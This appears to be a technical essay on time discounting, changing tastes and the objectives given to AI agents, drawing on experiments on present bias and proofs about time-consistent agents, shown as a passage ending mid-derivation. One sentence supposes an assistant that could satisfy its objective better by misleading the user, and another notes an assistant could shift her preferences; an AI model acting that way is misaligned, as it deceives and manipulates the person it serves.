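# Static and dynamic models of human preference: discounting, changing tastes and the objectives given to AI agents

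## Static and dynamic models of preference

A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who prefers salad to fries ranks salad higher and, if nothing interferes, picks it when both are on the menu. Economists and psychologists build models of preference to predict what people will choose, and computer scientists use the same models to specify what a machine should do on a person's behalf. A static model uses one fixed ranking of outcomes to explain a person's choices at every date. A dynamic model lets the ranking depend on the date, or on a condition such as hunger, and includes a rule for how the ranking changes.

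Most AI systems that act for people rest on static models of preference, which fit people badly in two ways. People give less weight to later outcomes, often in a way that leads them to abandon their own plans as the time to act approaches. Their tastes also change with age and experience, and sometimes under the influence of the AI system itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Telling the assistant to do what Alice wants does not settle which request it should follow, because she has wanted both.

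### Rewards, policies and discounting

An assistant like Alice's faces a sequential decision problem, in which it acts repeatedly and each action affects the situation it faces next. The standard formal version, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. It also has a reward function, which gives each action in each state a number for how good it is. For a lunch-ordering assistant, the state might include the day and what the kitchen has in stock, and the actions are the possible orders. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

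Once rewards arrive at different dates, someone has to decide how much the later ones count. A discount function d(t) is the weight that a reward gets when it lies t periods ahead, with d(0) = 1. Economists took their standard discount function from a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In the notation of Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a person at date t values a stream of consumption from now until a final date T at

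$$U_t(c_t,\dots,c_T)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} D(k)\,u(c_{t+k}), \qquad D(k)=\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^k$$

Here u is instantaneous utility, the person's well-being in a single period. It has the same role as the assistant's reward function. The discount rate ρ determines how fast the weights fall. If γ = 1/(1+ρ), then d(t) = γ^t. This is exponential discounting, in which each additional period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

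A small sum shows how it works. Suppose a salad yields 25 units of utility in the period when the woman eats it and 200 in the period after, while fries yield 100 in each. (The numbers come from Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, who use them for a generic "virtue" and "vice".) Let γ be 0.9, and let the meal arrive one period from now, so that three periods count:

- Salad: 0 + 0.9 × 25 + 0.81 × 200 = 184.5
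- Fries: 0 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.81 × 100 = 171

Salad has the higher total. It also does if the meal arrives at once, when the totals are 25 + 0.9 × 200 = 205 for salad and 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 for fries. Bringing the meal one period closer divides both totals by 0.9, which cannot change their order. Her plan is therefore time-consistent, meaning that, without new information, she will still judge it best when the time comes to carry it out.

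Samuelson noticed this property. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that he wanted to measure utility and introduced choices over time as a means to that end. He assumed constant tastes and prices, took a constant discount rate "for simplicity", and remarked that a person who discounts afresh from each new moment would keep making the same decisions. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a discounted sum. Frederick and colleagues report that he disavowed any connection between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists adopted the formula anyway, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policy. A designer who has an AI system use a discounted sum to measure someone's welfare relies on the connection Samuelson disavowed.

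### What stays fixed in a static model

A person with static preferences may choose differently as the menu or the weather changes, but she evaluates the results by the same standard. Someone who wants soup on cold days and salad on hot ones has a single ranking over combinations of weather and lunch. A fixed ranking can also depend on the date. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone whose preference for wine is tied to particular days. She and her later self agree on whether wine or no wine is better on day 10, so their preferences do not conflict.

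A fixed utility function can account for many apparent changes in preference if its inputs are broad enough. Taken strictly, the discounted-utility formula implies that where someone ate last night does not affect their choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Samuelson conceded in 1952 that drinking wine yesterday can be expected to affect today's choice between wine and milk. A modeller can repair the formula by counting last night's dinner as part of tonight's outcome. Frederick and colleagues recommend treating habits in roughly this way, as an interaction between consumption at different dates, without changing the utility function. A modeller can also include hunger as an input to a single reward function.

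Carroll and colleagues find that turning a dynamic model into a static one by adding inputs doesn't settle which of a person's rankings to use. Even with her hunger or values included in the state, someone must still decide whether to score a meal by her ranking when she ordered it, when she eats it, or a year later. They prove that for any such decision there is an ordinary Markov decision process with exactly the same best policies, and one can build it by recording the whole history in the state. Because a static model exists for every choice of ranking, putting the problem in static form doesn't help anyone choose between them.

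A practical test is to fix the outcomes, including their date and circumstances, and check whether a person ranks them differently at two times. If on the 5th of the month she prefers salad on the 12th to fries on the 12th, but on the 12th she prefers the fries, having learned nothing new, then no fixed ranking of outcomes explains both choices, unless one was a mistake.

### One pair of orders, four explanations

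Suppose that on Monday the 5th a woman orders fries for right now and a salad for Monday the 12th. The two orders do not contradict each other. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, makes the same point about people who take a smaller payment today but would wait for a larger one if both payments were in the future. A conflict arises only if they later depart from their plan. At least four models fit the woman's two orders, but they make different predictions about the 12th.

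One possibility is a fixed taste with random error. In the usual version, which computer scientists call Boltzmann rationality, the probability that she picks the salad is

$$P(\text{salad})=\frac{e^{\lambda r_s}}{e^{\lambda r_s}+e^{\lambda r_f}}$$

where r_s and r_f are the rewards of salad and fries, and a larger λ means fewer slips. On this account one of Monday's orders was a slip. If she picks salad 70% of the time, the chance of salad followed by fries is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the chance of fries followed by salad is also 21%. Over many weeks her reversals should run equally in both directions, and delay should make no difference. An assistant that relies on this model pools all her past orders, works out which meal she picks more often, and sends that meal on both days.

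Or her tastes are fixed and she has present bias, an extra weight on the immediate period over all later ones. Read and van Leeuwen model this with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which applies one extra drop, β, between now and everything later. With β = 0.5 and no other discounting, her scores on the 5th for lunch on the 12th are 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 for salad and 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 for fries. For lunch today, salad scores 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and fries score 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. The meals' utilities are the same in both cases, so the switch comes only from the delay. (Hyperbolic discounting, a smooth curve on which a further period of delay matters less the further off the reward is, can produce the same switch.) If she weighs delays on the 12th just as she did on the 5th, an assumption Halevy calls time invariance, then on the 12th she will want fries that day and order salad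 for the 19th. The assistant can know her tastes perfectly and still not know which meal to send. If it adds up her utilities without β, salad scores higher, by 225 to 200. If it applies her own weights at each lunchtime, it will send fries every Monday, even though she prefers salad for the following Monday each time.

A third explanation is hunger. She is ravenous now, and next Monday's delivery comes right after a lunch meeting. She ranks fries first when she is hungry and salad first when she is not, regardless of the delay. On the 12th she will be content with the salad if she ate at the meeting, but will ask for fries if someone cancelled it. An assistant using this model needs to predict how hungry she will be when the food arrives. It can also influence her preference, since sending a snack at eleven could change what she wants at one.

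The last candidate is a fixed taste with new information. If she has seen that today's lettuce is wilted, the salad on the 12th stands unless the lettuce is bad again. If her doctor rang between the two orders with good news about her cholesterol, she has a reason to change next week's order straight away. Either way, she would have ordered fries for today from the start had she known. The assistant should find and pass on information relevant to the meal, and reopen old orders when the facts behind them change. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to describe such a shift as a change in the reward function. They add that modelling beliefs separately still requires a value judgement. The designer would want an objective that the assistant cannot satisfy better by misleading her, such as one that scores each meal as she would if her beliefs were correct.

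Read and van Leeuwen ran an experiment that is close to this example and helps to weigh the four accounts. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. They approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told them at which of those two times the snack would arrive. A week later they returned and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked people what they wanted right away. Of the 99 who had picked a healthy snack in advance, roughly 70 switched to an unhealthy one. Of the 101 who had picked an unhealthy snack, about 5 switched to a healthy one. Random error that is equally common at both dates would make those two numbers about equal, so it cannot be the main explanation.

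Hunger had a large effect on what people ordered. The share choosing an unhealthy snack a week ahead was 26% among people who were full when they chose and would be full at delivery, and 78% among people who were hungry at both times. Appetite at the moment of choosing shifted the orders even though the food was a week away, so these people were not simply forecasting their later hunger and applying one settled ranking to it. But hunger does not explain everything. In the group that was full both times, 62% of the 37 who had chosen fruit switched away from it on the day, with no change in appetite to account for it. Present bias does account for it, and people are unlikely to have learned anything relevant about the fruit in a week. The researchers used the time of day to set hunger and did not measure it, and they reminded hesitant people that they could have any snack they liked, which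 may have led a few to change their choices. Even so, the gap between 70 and 5 is large, and hunger and present bias most likely both affected the same people.

### Writing an objective down, or learning one

Suppose that on the 12th the woman tells the assistant to cancel the salad and send fries. The message is the same under all four models, but the right response differs. If she is present-biased, an assistant programmed to keep to the order of the 5th protects her from a passing temptation. If her doctor has since given her good news, the same assistant keeps delivering salad after her reason for eating it has gone. An assistant that always obeys her latest message adapts to the good news but does not protect her from the temptation. Alice's case is harder because she asked in advance for her later requests to be refused, and her two instructions do not reveal whether her resolve has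 since weakened, she has learned something, or she has come to care about different things.

Learning the objective from behaviour does not avoid the problem. Suppose an assistant has a record of twenty orders from a user, ten for the following week, all salad, and ten for immediate delivery, all fries. If its designer has built in a fixed taste with random error, the best fit gives salad and fries equal reward (r_s = r_f). The assistant concludes that she is indifferent and lets a small discount on either dish decide her lunch, even though she showed a firm preference each time she ordered. Twenty thousand orders in the same pattern would only make it more confident in that conclusion. If the record holds only immediate orders, the assistant concludes that she likes fries better. Carroll and colleagues observe that reward-learning methods generally assume Boltzmann rationality, a model they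 call clearly wrong, and therefore treat biases, passing urges and mistaken beliefs as part of the person's reward.

Learned discount rates have a similar weakness. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt about whether it will arrive and the expectation that one's tastes will have changed. They reserve "time preference" for preferring immediate utility over delayed utility. Choices between sooner and later rewards show only the combined effect of these reasons. If the woman has been turning down better lunches next week because deliveries often fail to turn up, an assistant that can guarantee delivery should not keep discounting next week's lunch on her behalf.

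## Hyperbolic discounting and the evidence for it

Researchers can measure this combined effect without knowing its causes. They offer someone a sum today or a larger sum later and vary the amounts until she has no preference between them. If she values $80 now and $100 in a year equally, her weight on a year's delay is 0.8, assuming an extra dollar matters equally to her at both dates. Repeating the question for other delays gives more points on her discount function. In most such measurements, the weight at first falls by a large proportion with each added month of delay and later by smaller proportions, whereas an exponential curve would fall by the same proportion every month. Many economists and psychologists have taken this shape as evidence that people will abandon their own plans, but the shape alone is not enough to establish that.

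### The formulas and the reversal

Hyperbolic discounting has a single parameter, k, which sets how steeply the weights fall:

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The quasi-hyperbolic formula, which the economist David Laibson proposed in 1997, combines the extra drop β with an exponential curve:

$$d(0)=1,\qquad d(t)=\beta\delta^{t}\quad (t\ge 1,\ 0<\beta<1)$$

The formulas differ in the ratio d(t+1)/d(t), the share of a reward's value that survives one more period of delay. Under exponential discounting this ratio is γ for every t. Under hyperbolic discounting it is (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t+1)), which climbs towards 1 as t grows. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting it is βδ for the first period and δ from then on. With γ = 0.9, k = 0.2 per day, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.97, the ratios are:

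| Extra day of delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| today to tomorrow | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.873 |
| day 1 to day 2 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.970 |
| day 5 to day 6 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.970 |
| day 30 to day 31 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Suppose a woman with k = 0.2 per day can have $100 on some date or $110 a day later. If the $100 is due today, she values the two payments at 100 and 110/1.2 = 91.7, so she takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days later, the values become 100/7 = 14.3 and 110/7.2 = 15.3, so she prefers to wait for the $110. She values both at 50 when the $100 is five days away. If she applies the same curve from each new date, she will plan to wait for the $110, then switch to the $100 when it is less than five days away.

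For a smaller sum S and a larger sum L that arrives m periods after it, the break-even point comes when the smaller sum is

$$s^*=\frac{mS}{L-S}-\frac{1}{k}$$

periods away. With the numbers above that is 10 − 5 = 5. If the result is negative, she waits for the larger sum at every distance and never reverses.

Exponential discounting cannot produce the switch, because the delay before the first payment cancels out, as it did with the salad and the fries. If the $100 is s days away and the $110 comes a day later, their values are 100γ^s and 110γ^(s+1). Dividing both by γ^s leaves 100 and 110γ. If γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909, she waits for the $110 however far away the money is, and if γ is below that she never waits. The same cancellation works for any two sums and any gap between them.

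The quasi-hyperbolic discounter also reverses her preference, but only when the $100 is available at once. She then values $110 tomorrow at 110 × 0.873 = 96, so she takes $100 today. When both payments lie in the future, β multiplies both and cancels, so she compares 110 × 0.97 = 106.7 with 100 and waits. The modeller chooses the length of a period, so the formula doesn't fix how long "at once" lasts, and this matters in the experiments.

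### What one sitting can prove

Both discounters reverse their plans because they apply the same weights again from every new date. Halevy shows how much depends on that assumption by separating three properties that researchers had tended to run together. A student names three amounts, each the smallest payment she would accept a week late in place of $100 on time:

- a, which she names today, for $100 due today
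- b, which she names today, for $100 due in four weeks
- c, which she names in four weeks, for $100 due that same day

Stationarity means that adding the same delay to both options does not change her choice, so a = b. Time invariance means that her ranking depends on how far off the payments are and not on the calendar date, so a = c. Time consistency means that she ranks the same two dated payments the same way whenever she is asked, so b = c. Any two of these equations imply the third, which gives Halevy's result that any two of the properties imply the third, so nobody can violate exactly one of them. His general proof takes the same steps for any pair of payments and any dates.

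The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day violates stationarity. Today, she would want $240 to wait one week, but only about $121 to wait from week 4 to week 5. Because her weights depend only on delay, she will want $240 for that second wait once week 4 arrives, so she is time-inconsistent.

Now suppose a student asks for $103 to wait a week at either date, so her answers are stationary. In week 4 her rent is due and her account is unexpectedly empty, so she asks for $110. Her choices violate both time invariance and time consistency, although there was no sign of this in the first sitting.

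A student whose rent is due today is in a different position. She asks $110 to wait from today and $103 to wait from week 4, and when week 4 comes she still asks $103. Her answers today look just like present bias, yet she never changes her mind. (Schwarz's wine drinker, whose preference is tied to particular days, belongs with her. He thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity none.)

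A reversal within one sitting therefore shows only that someone's preferences are not stationary. Whether she will abandon her plan depends on c, and finding c without assuming its value requires asking her again later.

### Pigeons and imaginary dollars

Some of the earliest evidence did follow the same subjects over time. In an experiment the psychologist George Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons got a small amount of food at once if they pecked a lit key, and a larger amount after a delay if they left it alone. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then gave them another key, some seconds earlier, whose only effect was to stop the first key from lighting up. Three of the ten birds pecked it consistently, and left it alone when it had no such effect. Those three chose the larger amount in advance but could not wait for it once the first key was lit. The other seven did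 not learn to use the earlier key, so the experiment shows that the reversal is possible in an animal, but not how common it is.

In people, Ainslie and a colleague tested preferences by asking questions. Many subjects said they would take $50 immediately over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. Some still preferred the $50 at three months, but switched to the $100 when the choice was between $50 in twelve months and $100 in eighteen. This later switch is hard to explain with the quasi-hyperbolic formula, because β cancels once both payments lie in the future, but it is consistent with a smooth hyperbola.

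The figures that economists know best come from a 1981 paper by Richard Thaler. Subjects were typically indifferent between $15 immediately and $30 after three months, $60 after a year or $100 after three years. These answers imply continuously compounded annual discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate throughout. A single hyperbola does not fit either, because the three answers require a k of 4, 3 and 1.9 per year. Even the largest of these is only about 0.011 per day, far below the 0.2 in the example above. A person with that k would always wait an extra day for $110 rather than take $100, however soon the $100 was available. If the larger amount were $101, her preference would reverse, and she would take the $100 when it was less than about nine days away.

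Thaler's evidence has two weaknesses apart from the imaginary money. He collected it in one sitting, so it cannot show that anyone changes her mind. He also compared delays of different lengths that all start now, whereas the reversal argument depends on comparing delays of the same length that start at different times.

### Asking again four weeks later

Halevy's own experiment measures all three amounts. He ran it in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, which students had to attend anyway, so that collecting a later payment cost them no extra trip. Each student went down a list of choices between $100 on one date and between $99 and $110 a week later, once for $100 due immediately and once for $100 due in four weeks. Four weeks on, the students faced the immediate choice again without seeing their earlier answers. A coin toss decided whether the old or the new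 answers would count for the later payment. (Most students received money from parallel lists built around $10, and a few from the $100 lists.) The 117 students in the main analysis divide as follows, counting any difference between two amounts as a violation:

| Properties that hold | Students |
|---|---|
| all three | 41 |
| time invariance only | 12 |
| stationarity only | 25 |
| time consistency only | 15 |
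| none | 24 |

A hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounter belongs in the row for time invariance only. Twelve students were in that row, and only three of them were more impatient about the immediate payment than about the distant one. Of all the students, 56 (48%) were time-consistent. A researcher who had stopped after the first sitting would have found 51 students with non-stationary choices, but 15 of them kept to their plans. The researcher would also have missed 25 of the 61 students who did not keep to their plans.

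Students might have repeated their old answers to hedge against the coin toss. Halevy ran the experiment again with 59 students who did not know a second round of choices was coming, and only their later answers counted. The share of time-consistent students was 42%, so hedging can't explain much of the consistency. Counting a one-dollar difference as a change of mind is also strict, because an indifferent student might mark either line. Allowing a difference of one step raises the time-consistent share to 60% in the main experiment and 56% in the repeat.

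Of the 61 time-inconsistent students, 37 had moved towards the immediate payment, which is not significantly more than half. Many of those 37 may have been short of cash. Someone short of cash would take every immediate payment on a list, and 18 of the 37 were among the 25 students who did so on one of the $100 lists. Halevy concludes that present bias is not the main source of time-inconsistent choices, and his data support this for small sums of money.

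### Money and work

Money is an odd thing to test this theory with, because discounting formulas concern when a person enjoys or suffers something, and someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today. If she can borrow and save, her choices between dated payments should reveal little beyond the interest rates she faces. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, therefore had Berkeley students make choices about tedious work, which they could neither bank nor borrow against.

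The jobs were transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and completing lines in the game Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. At a rate of 1:0.5, for example, each task done in week 2 removed half a task from week 3. In week 2, on the day that week's tasks were due, they divided the tasks again at the same rates. The computer then picked one decision from either week for them to carry out, and was more likely to pick one made in week 2. Everyone had to do at least ten tasks of each job every week, so shifting work between weeks did not spare anyone the bother of logging on. Those who finished the study received $100 in week 7, however they had divided the tasks.

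The 80 students in the main analysis gave themselves about 9% more work for week 2 when they decided a week ahead than when they decided on the day. In the online appendix, which adds nine students whose allocations barely varied, β for work was 0.86. The same students also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with the earliest payment made immediately in cash. For money, β was 0.974, and 0.988 when the researchers used only the three-week delays. The students who postponed work were also the ones who chose to commit themselves in advance when they could.

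Halevy objects that the students made their early decisions in a laboratory and their later ones online, and that the unequal odds that a decision would count could alone produce inconsistency. He adds that in a replication with even odds, the difference was significant only at high exchange rates. Risk does seem to matter, but Reddinger (2025) suggests that it hides present bias. Workers in that experiment allocated thirty to fifty minutes of tasks either two days ahead or just before the work, and they showed far greater present bias when the decision was certain to take effect.

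People may also postpone work for reasons other than present bias. In an effort experiment by Gibson and colleagues, people's responses to information about their own past choices ruled out present bias as the only cause of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. Someone who keeps expecting next week to be quieter than it turns out to be will put work off every week without giving today any special weight. An assistant could help her with a better forecast, but that would not help someone who postpones work because they mind doing it today more than doing it later.

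*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pools 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates. On average, people showed a modest present bias, but the estimates varied widely between studies, mainly depending on whether the reward was money or something else. Imai and colleagues also found some selective reporting in favour of present bias, and correcting for it weakened the contrast between money and other rewards. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) still describe present bias as robust for effort but often small or statistically insignificant for money.

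Payment timing may partly explain the weak present bias found for money. In a laboratory experiment in Kenya with 494 participants, *How Soon is Now?* compared same-day payments that reached people's phones right after the session with payments that arrived at the close of business. β was between 0.90 and 0.92 for the instant transfers, but the strong present bias disappeared when payment came a few hours later. If "now" lasts only hours, experiments that mail a cheque or pay the next day miss the period when people are impatient. The result also counts against the view that experiments with money can't detect present bias, since participants could presumably save an instant transfer as easily as a later one.

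The strongest evidence that people change their minds therefore involves things they consume or endure on the spot, such as the snacks in the Amsterdam study or an hour of transcription. Evidence that the whole discount function is hyperbolic comes mostly from questions about money with long and varied delays, and the answers to those questions have other possible explanations.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

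A reward that lies in the future may never arrive. Suppose a promised payment falls through at a constant rate λ per day, so that it survives t days with probability e^(−λt). A person who knew λ and cared about nothing else would discount exponentially. Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that a person who does not know λ will behave differently. Let her belief about it have the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that the average rate is k. Her estimate of the chance that the payment survives t days is then

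$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

which is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The curve flattens because a promise that has already survived for a month is probably one of the safe ones.

This person has no reason to abandon her plans. If the promise is still good after s days, she lowers her estimate of the average risk from k to k/(1 + ks). With k = 0.2, she prefers on day 0 to wait for the $110 on day 31 rather than take the $100 on day 30. On day 30, with both payments still on offer, her k has fallen to 0.2/7, or about 0.029, so she values the $110 due tomorrow at 106.9 and waits as planned. The woman with a hyperbolic preference valued it at 91.7 and took the $100. However, if a stranger offered this person $100 now or $110 tomorrow on day 30, her k for that new offer would be 0.2 and she would take the $100. An observer who compared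 that choice with her plan on day 0 might wrongly record a reversal.

On this account the curve expresses a belief about the world, which could be a sound one, and the curve should disappear when someone guarantees the payment. The 15 students in Halevy's experiment who were non-stationary but time-consistent fit this account well. He suggests that some did not trust the experimenter at first, while others expected to miss tutorials near the end of term, which would make them more impatient about the later dates. About half leaned each way. The account is less able to explain the behavior of the students at Berkeley, who changed their allocations when the day came and whose reward did not depend on which week they did the work.

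### Delays cut into pieces

Another rival explanation is that people discount more over a delay when researchers' questions divide it into parts, a pattern Daniel Read named subadditive discounting in 2001. Suppose a woman would accept $80 now in place of $100 in six months, and $80 in six months in place of $100 in twelve. Together, those answers imply that $100 in a year is worth $64 to her now. But when a researcher asks her about the whole year directly, she wants $70.

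No discount function, hyperbolic or not, can fit her answers. For any function d, the weight on twelve months equals the weight on the first six multiplied by the ratio for the second six. Her answers make that product 0.64, but she gives 0.70 for the full twelve months. She is equally impatient about both halves of the year, and moving two rewards further off together would not make her switch from one to the other. But a researcher who asked only about delays starting today would see a hyperbolic curve. Her six-month answer implies a loss of 36% a year and her twelve-month answer a loss of 30%, so she would seem to grow more patient as the delay lengthens.

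Subadditive discounting could produce Thaler's falling rates, because his delays all started immediately and differed in length, but it could not produce the switches Ainslie found, because the gap between the rewards stayed at six months. Subadditive discounting is hard to call a preference about time, since the amount a person demands for waiting a year depends on whether the questioner mentions the halfway point.

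### Mistakes in valuing delayed sums

People might answer this way because the calculation is difficult. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this idea by removing the delay. They asked participants to value, say, $50 in twelve months, and also "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each step removes 4% and the result is paid immediately. The right answer to the second question is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, however patient the participant is, and any other answer risks losing money.

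Participants undervalued payments after a few shrinkings and overvalued them after many, which produced the familiar hyperbolic curve. The annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of real delay and by 4.8 points, 86% as much, for each additional twelve shrinkings. When the researchers fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrinking problems, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 and a β of 0.85. That β would usually be interpreted as substantial present bias, but the shrinking problems involved no delay.

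This shows that mistakes alone can generate the curve. The evidence that they do so in real choices over time is more indirect. People who put a low value on a shrunken payment also tended to put a low value on the matching delayed payment, with a correlation of 0.34 after allowing for differences between the problems. Enke and colleagues asked a separate group of 645 participants how sure they were of each valuation and gave them some of the problems twice. Among answers that were both confident and consistent, impatience declined with delay only a tenth as fast as among the rest. The curve became more pronounced when participants had 25 seconds to answer and the amounts or dates were written as arithmetic problems, such as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" dollars for $40. Subadditivity appeared only in people who were unsure, and it was just as strong in problems without any delay.

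Enke and colleagues infer that valuation errors account for at least 90% of the decline in impatience. They get that figure by comparing confident answers with doubtful ones, but confident people may differ in other ways, including in how they feel about waiting. Most of the choices about delayed money were hypothetical, although a version with real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results. The hypothetical format let the researchers tell participants to assume the money was certain to arrive. The hyperbolic curve still appeared, so an unknown risk of losing the reward is unlikely to fully explain it.

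If the curve is largely an error, people would presumably want help correcting it, and some seem to know they need it. Enke and Graeber found that people who were uncertain how to value delayed sums were much more likely to follow expert advice. An assistant that shows a user what a delayed sum amounts to may then change her choice without overriding anything she cares about.

Some present bias survived all of these tests. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months into the future and kept the gap between them fixed, the implied annual discount rate fell by between 3 and 4 percentage points. People who were unsure of their answers showed no more of this effect than people who were confident, and the effect reversed in the shrinking problems. Trouble with long delays cannot produce the effect, because the gap is the same length in both questions. The Berkeley study also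 rules out this explanation, since its students always traded one week against the next. A test of whether a user is present-biased should therefore ask her about one fixed gap at two distances from the present. Fitting β to her valuations over many different delays would partly measure how well she handles compound interest.

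## Which discount functions let an agent keep its plans

The designer of an artificial agent chooses its discount function as part of its objective, whereas researchers have to measure a person's. Some choices produce an agent that keeps abandoning its own plans. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if an agent weighs a reward only by how far off it is, and uses the same weights at every date, it will keep its plans in every situation only if it discounts exponentially. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended the result to agents whose weights may also change with age.

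### The condition for stable plans

Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent uses at date k for a reward due at date t. It starts at date 0 with one list of weights and may use a different list at each later date. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it keeps its plans in every environment exactly when, for each date k, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^0_t \qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

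So the weights it uses at date k must be the original ones, all multiplied by the same number.

An agent keeps its plans if its list of discount weights at each later date is a multiple of its list at date 0, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every plan's score by that number and leaves the best plan unchanged. The condition is also necessary. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward r₁ at date t₁ and a reward r₂ at a later date t₂. At date 0 it prefers the earlier reward if r₁/r₂ is greater than $d^0_{t_2}/d^0_{t_1}$. At date k the threshold is $d^k_{t_2}/d^k_{t_1}$. If the two thresholds differ, there are rewards whose ratio lies between them, and the agent will plan at date 0 to take one reward but choose the other at date k. An agent that never reverses must therefore have the same ratio of weights at date 0 and date k for every pair of reward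 dates, which makes one list a multiple of the other.

The woman with k = 0.2 per day fails this test. For payments on days 30 and 31, her threshold is 0.972 on day 0 and 0.833 on day 30. The ratio of $100 to $110, 0.909, lies between them.

Strotz's result follows in a few lines. If the weights slide forward with the clock, then $d^k_t = d(t-k)$, and the condition for k = 1 becomes

$$d(t-1)=\alpha_1\,d(t) \qquad\text{for all } t\ge 1$$

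Since d(0) = 1, setting t = 1 gives α₁ = 1/d(1). Hence d(t) = d(1) × d(t−1), and repeating the step gives d(t) = d(1)^t. This is exponential discounting with γ = d(1). (An agent that doesn't discount at all has γ = 1 and is also consistent, although its total reward may be infinite.)

If the weights don't have to slide, many other curves also let an agent keep its plans. A designer can assign any weight to each calendar date, as long as the agent always uses the same weights. The weights can even follow a hyperbola. Suppose a reward on day t gets the weight 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t counts from the day the agent started running. On day 0, the agent prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. On day 30 it still uses the same weights, so it waits for the $110 as planned.

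But this agent's patience depends on its age. On day 0 it would take $100 immediately rather than $110 the next day, but on day 30 it would wait for the $110. Two copies that started a month apart would therefore choose differently if given the same offer on the same day. In Halevy's terms, the agent's preferences are time consistent but neither stationary nor time invariant.

Some designers might want an agent to become more patient as it ages. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) recommend weights of t^(−β), where t is the agent's age and β is above 1. They recommend these weights because the agent then looks further ahead as it gets older, and nobody has to choose a horizon for it. With β = 2, delaying a reward from date 1 to date 2 cuts its weight by three quarters, but delaying it from date 100 to date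 101 cuts its weight by only 2%.

### The agent that always postpones

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step the agent either stops or carries on. Carrying on gives no reward, and stopping at step t gives a one-time reward of (t+1)/(t+2). The reward for stopping is 1/2 at step 0, 2/3 at step 1 and 3/4 at step 2, and it keeps rising towards 1.

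An agent with a sliding horizon of two steps gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one, and ignores everything later. At step 0 it can get 1/2 by stopping now or 2/3 by stopping at step 1, so it plans to stop at step 1. At step 1 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at step 2, and puts off stopping again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never stops and earns nothing. A longer horizon wouldn't help, because with a horizon of a hundred steps the agent would always plan to stop ninety-nine steps later.

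An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 scores each stopping time, seen from step 0, as follows:

| Stop at step | Prize | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 0.583 |

The agent plans to stop at step 2. There, it compares 0.75 for stopping now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting one more step, so it stops.

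Many game-playing programs use a sliding horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures seem rare there, presumably because few strategic games reward postponement in this way. If a discount function is inconsistent, some environment would make the agent reverse its plans, but the agent may never encounter such an environment.

### What a small inconsistency costs

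No computer stores weights exactly, so it matters whether a slight departure from the condition can do as much damage as the two-step window. Lattimore and Hutter show that it cannot. They let the agent choose its best plan afresh at every step, and measure the loss by its original weights, as the value of the original plan minus the value of what the agent ends up doing. With rewards between 0 and 1,

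$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\varepsilon+D_{0,T}+\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}D_{k,k+1}$$

Here $D_{j,k}$ is the difference between the weights used at dates j and k, added up over the dates still ahead at the later of the two. T is the date by which the rest of the original plan is worth no more than ε.

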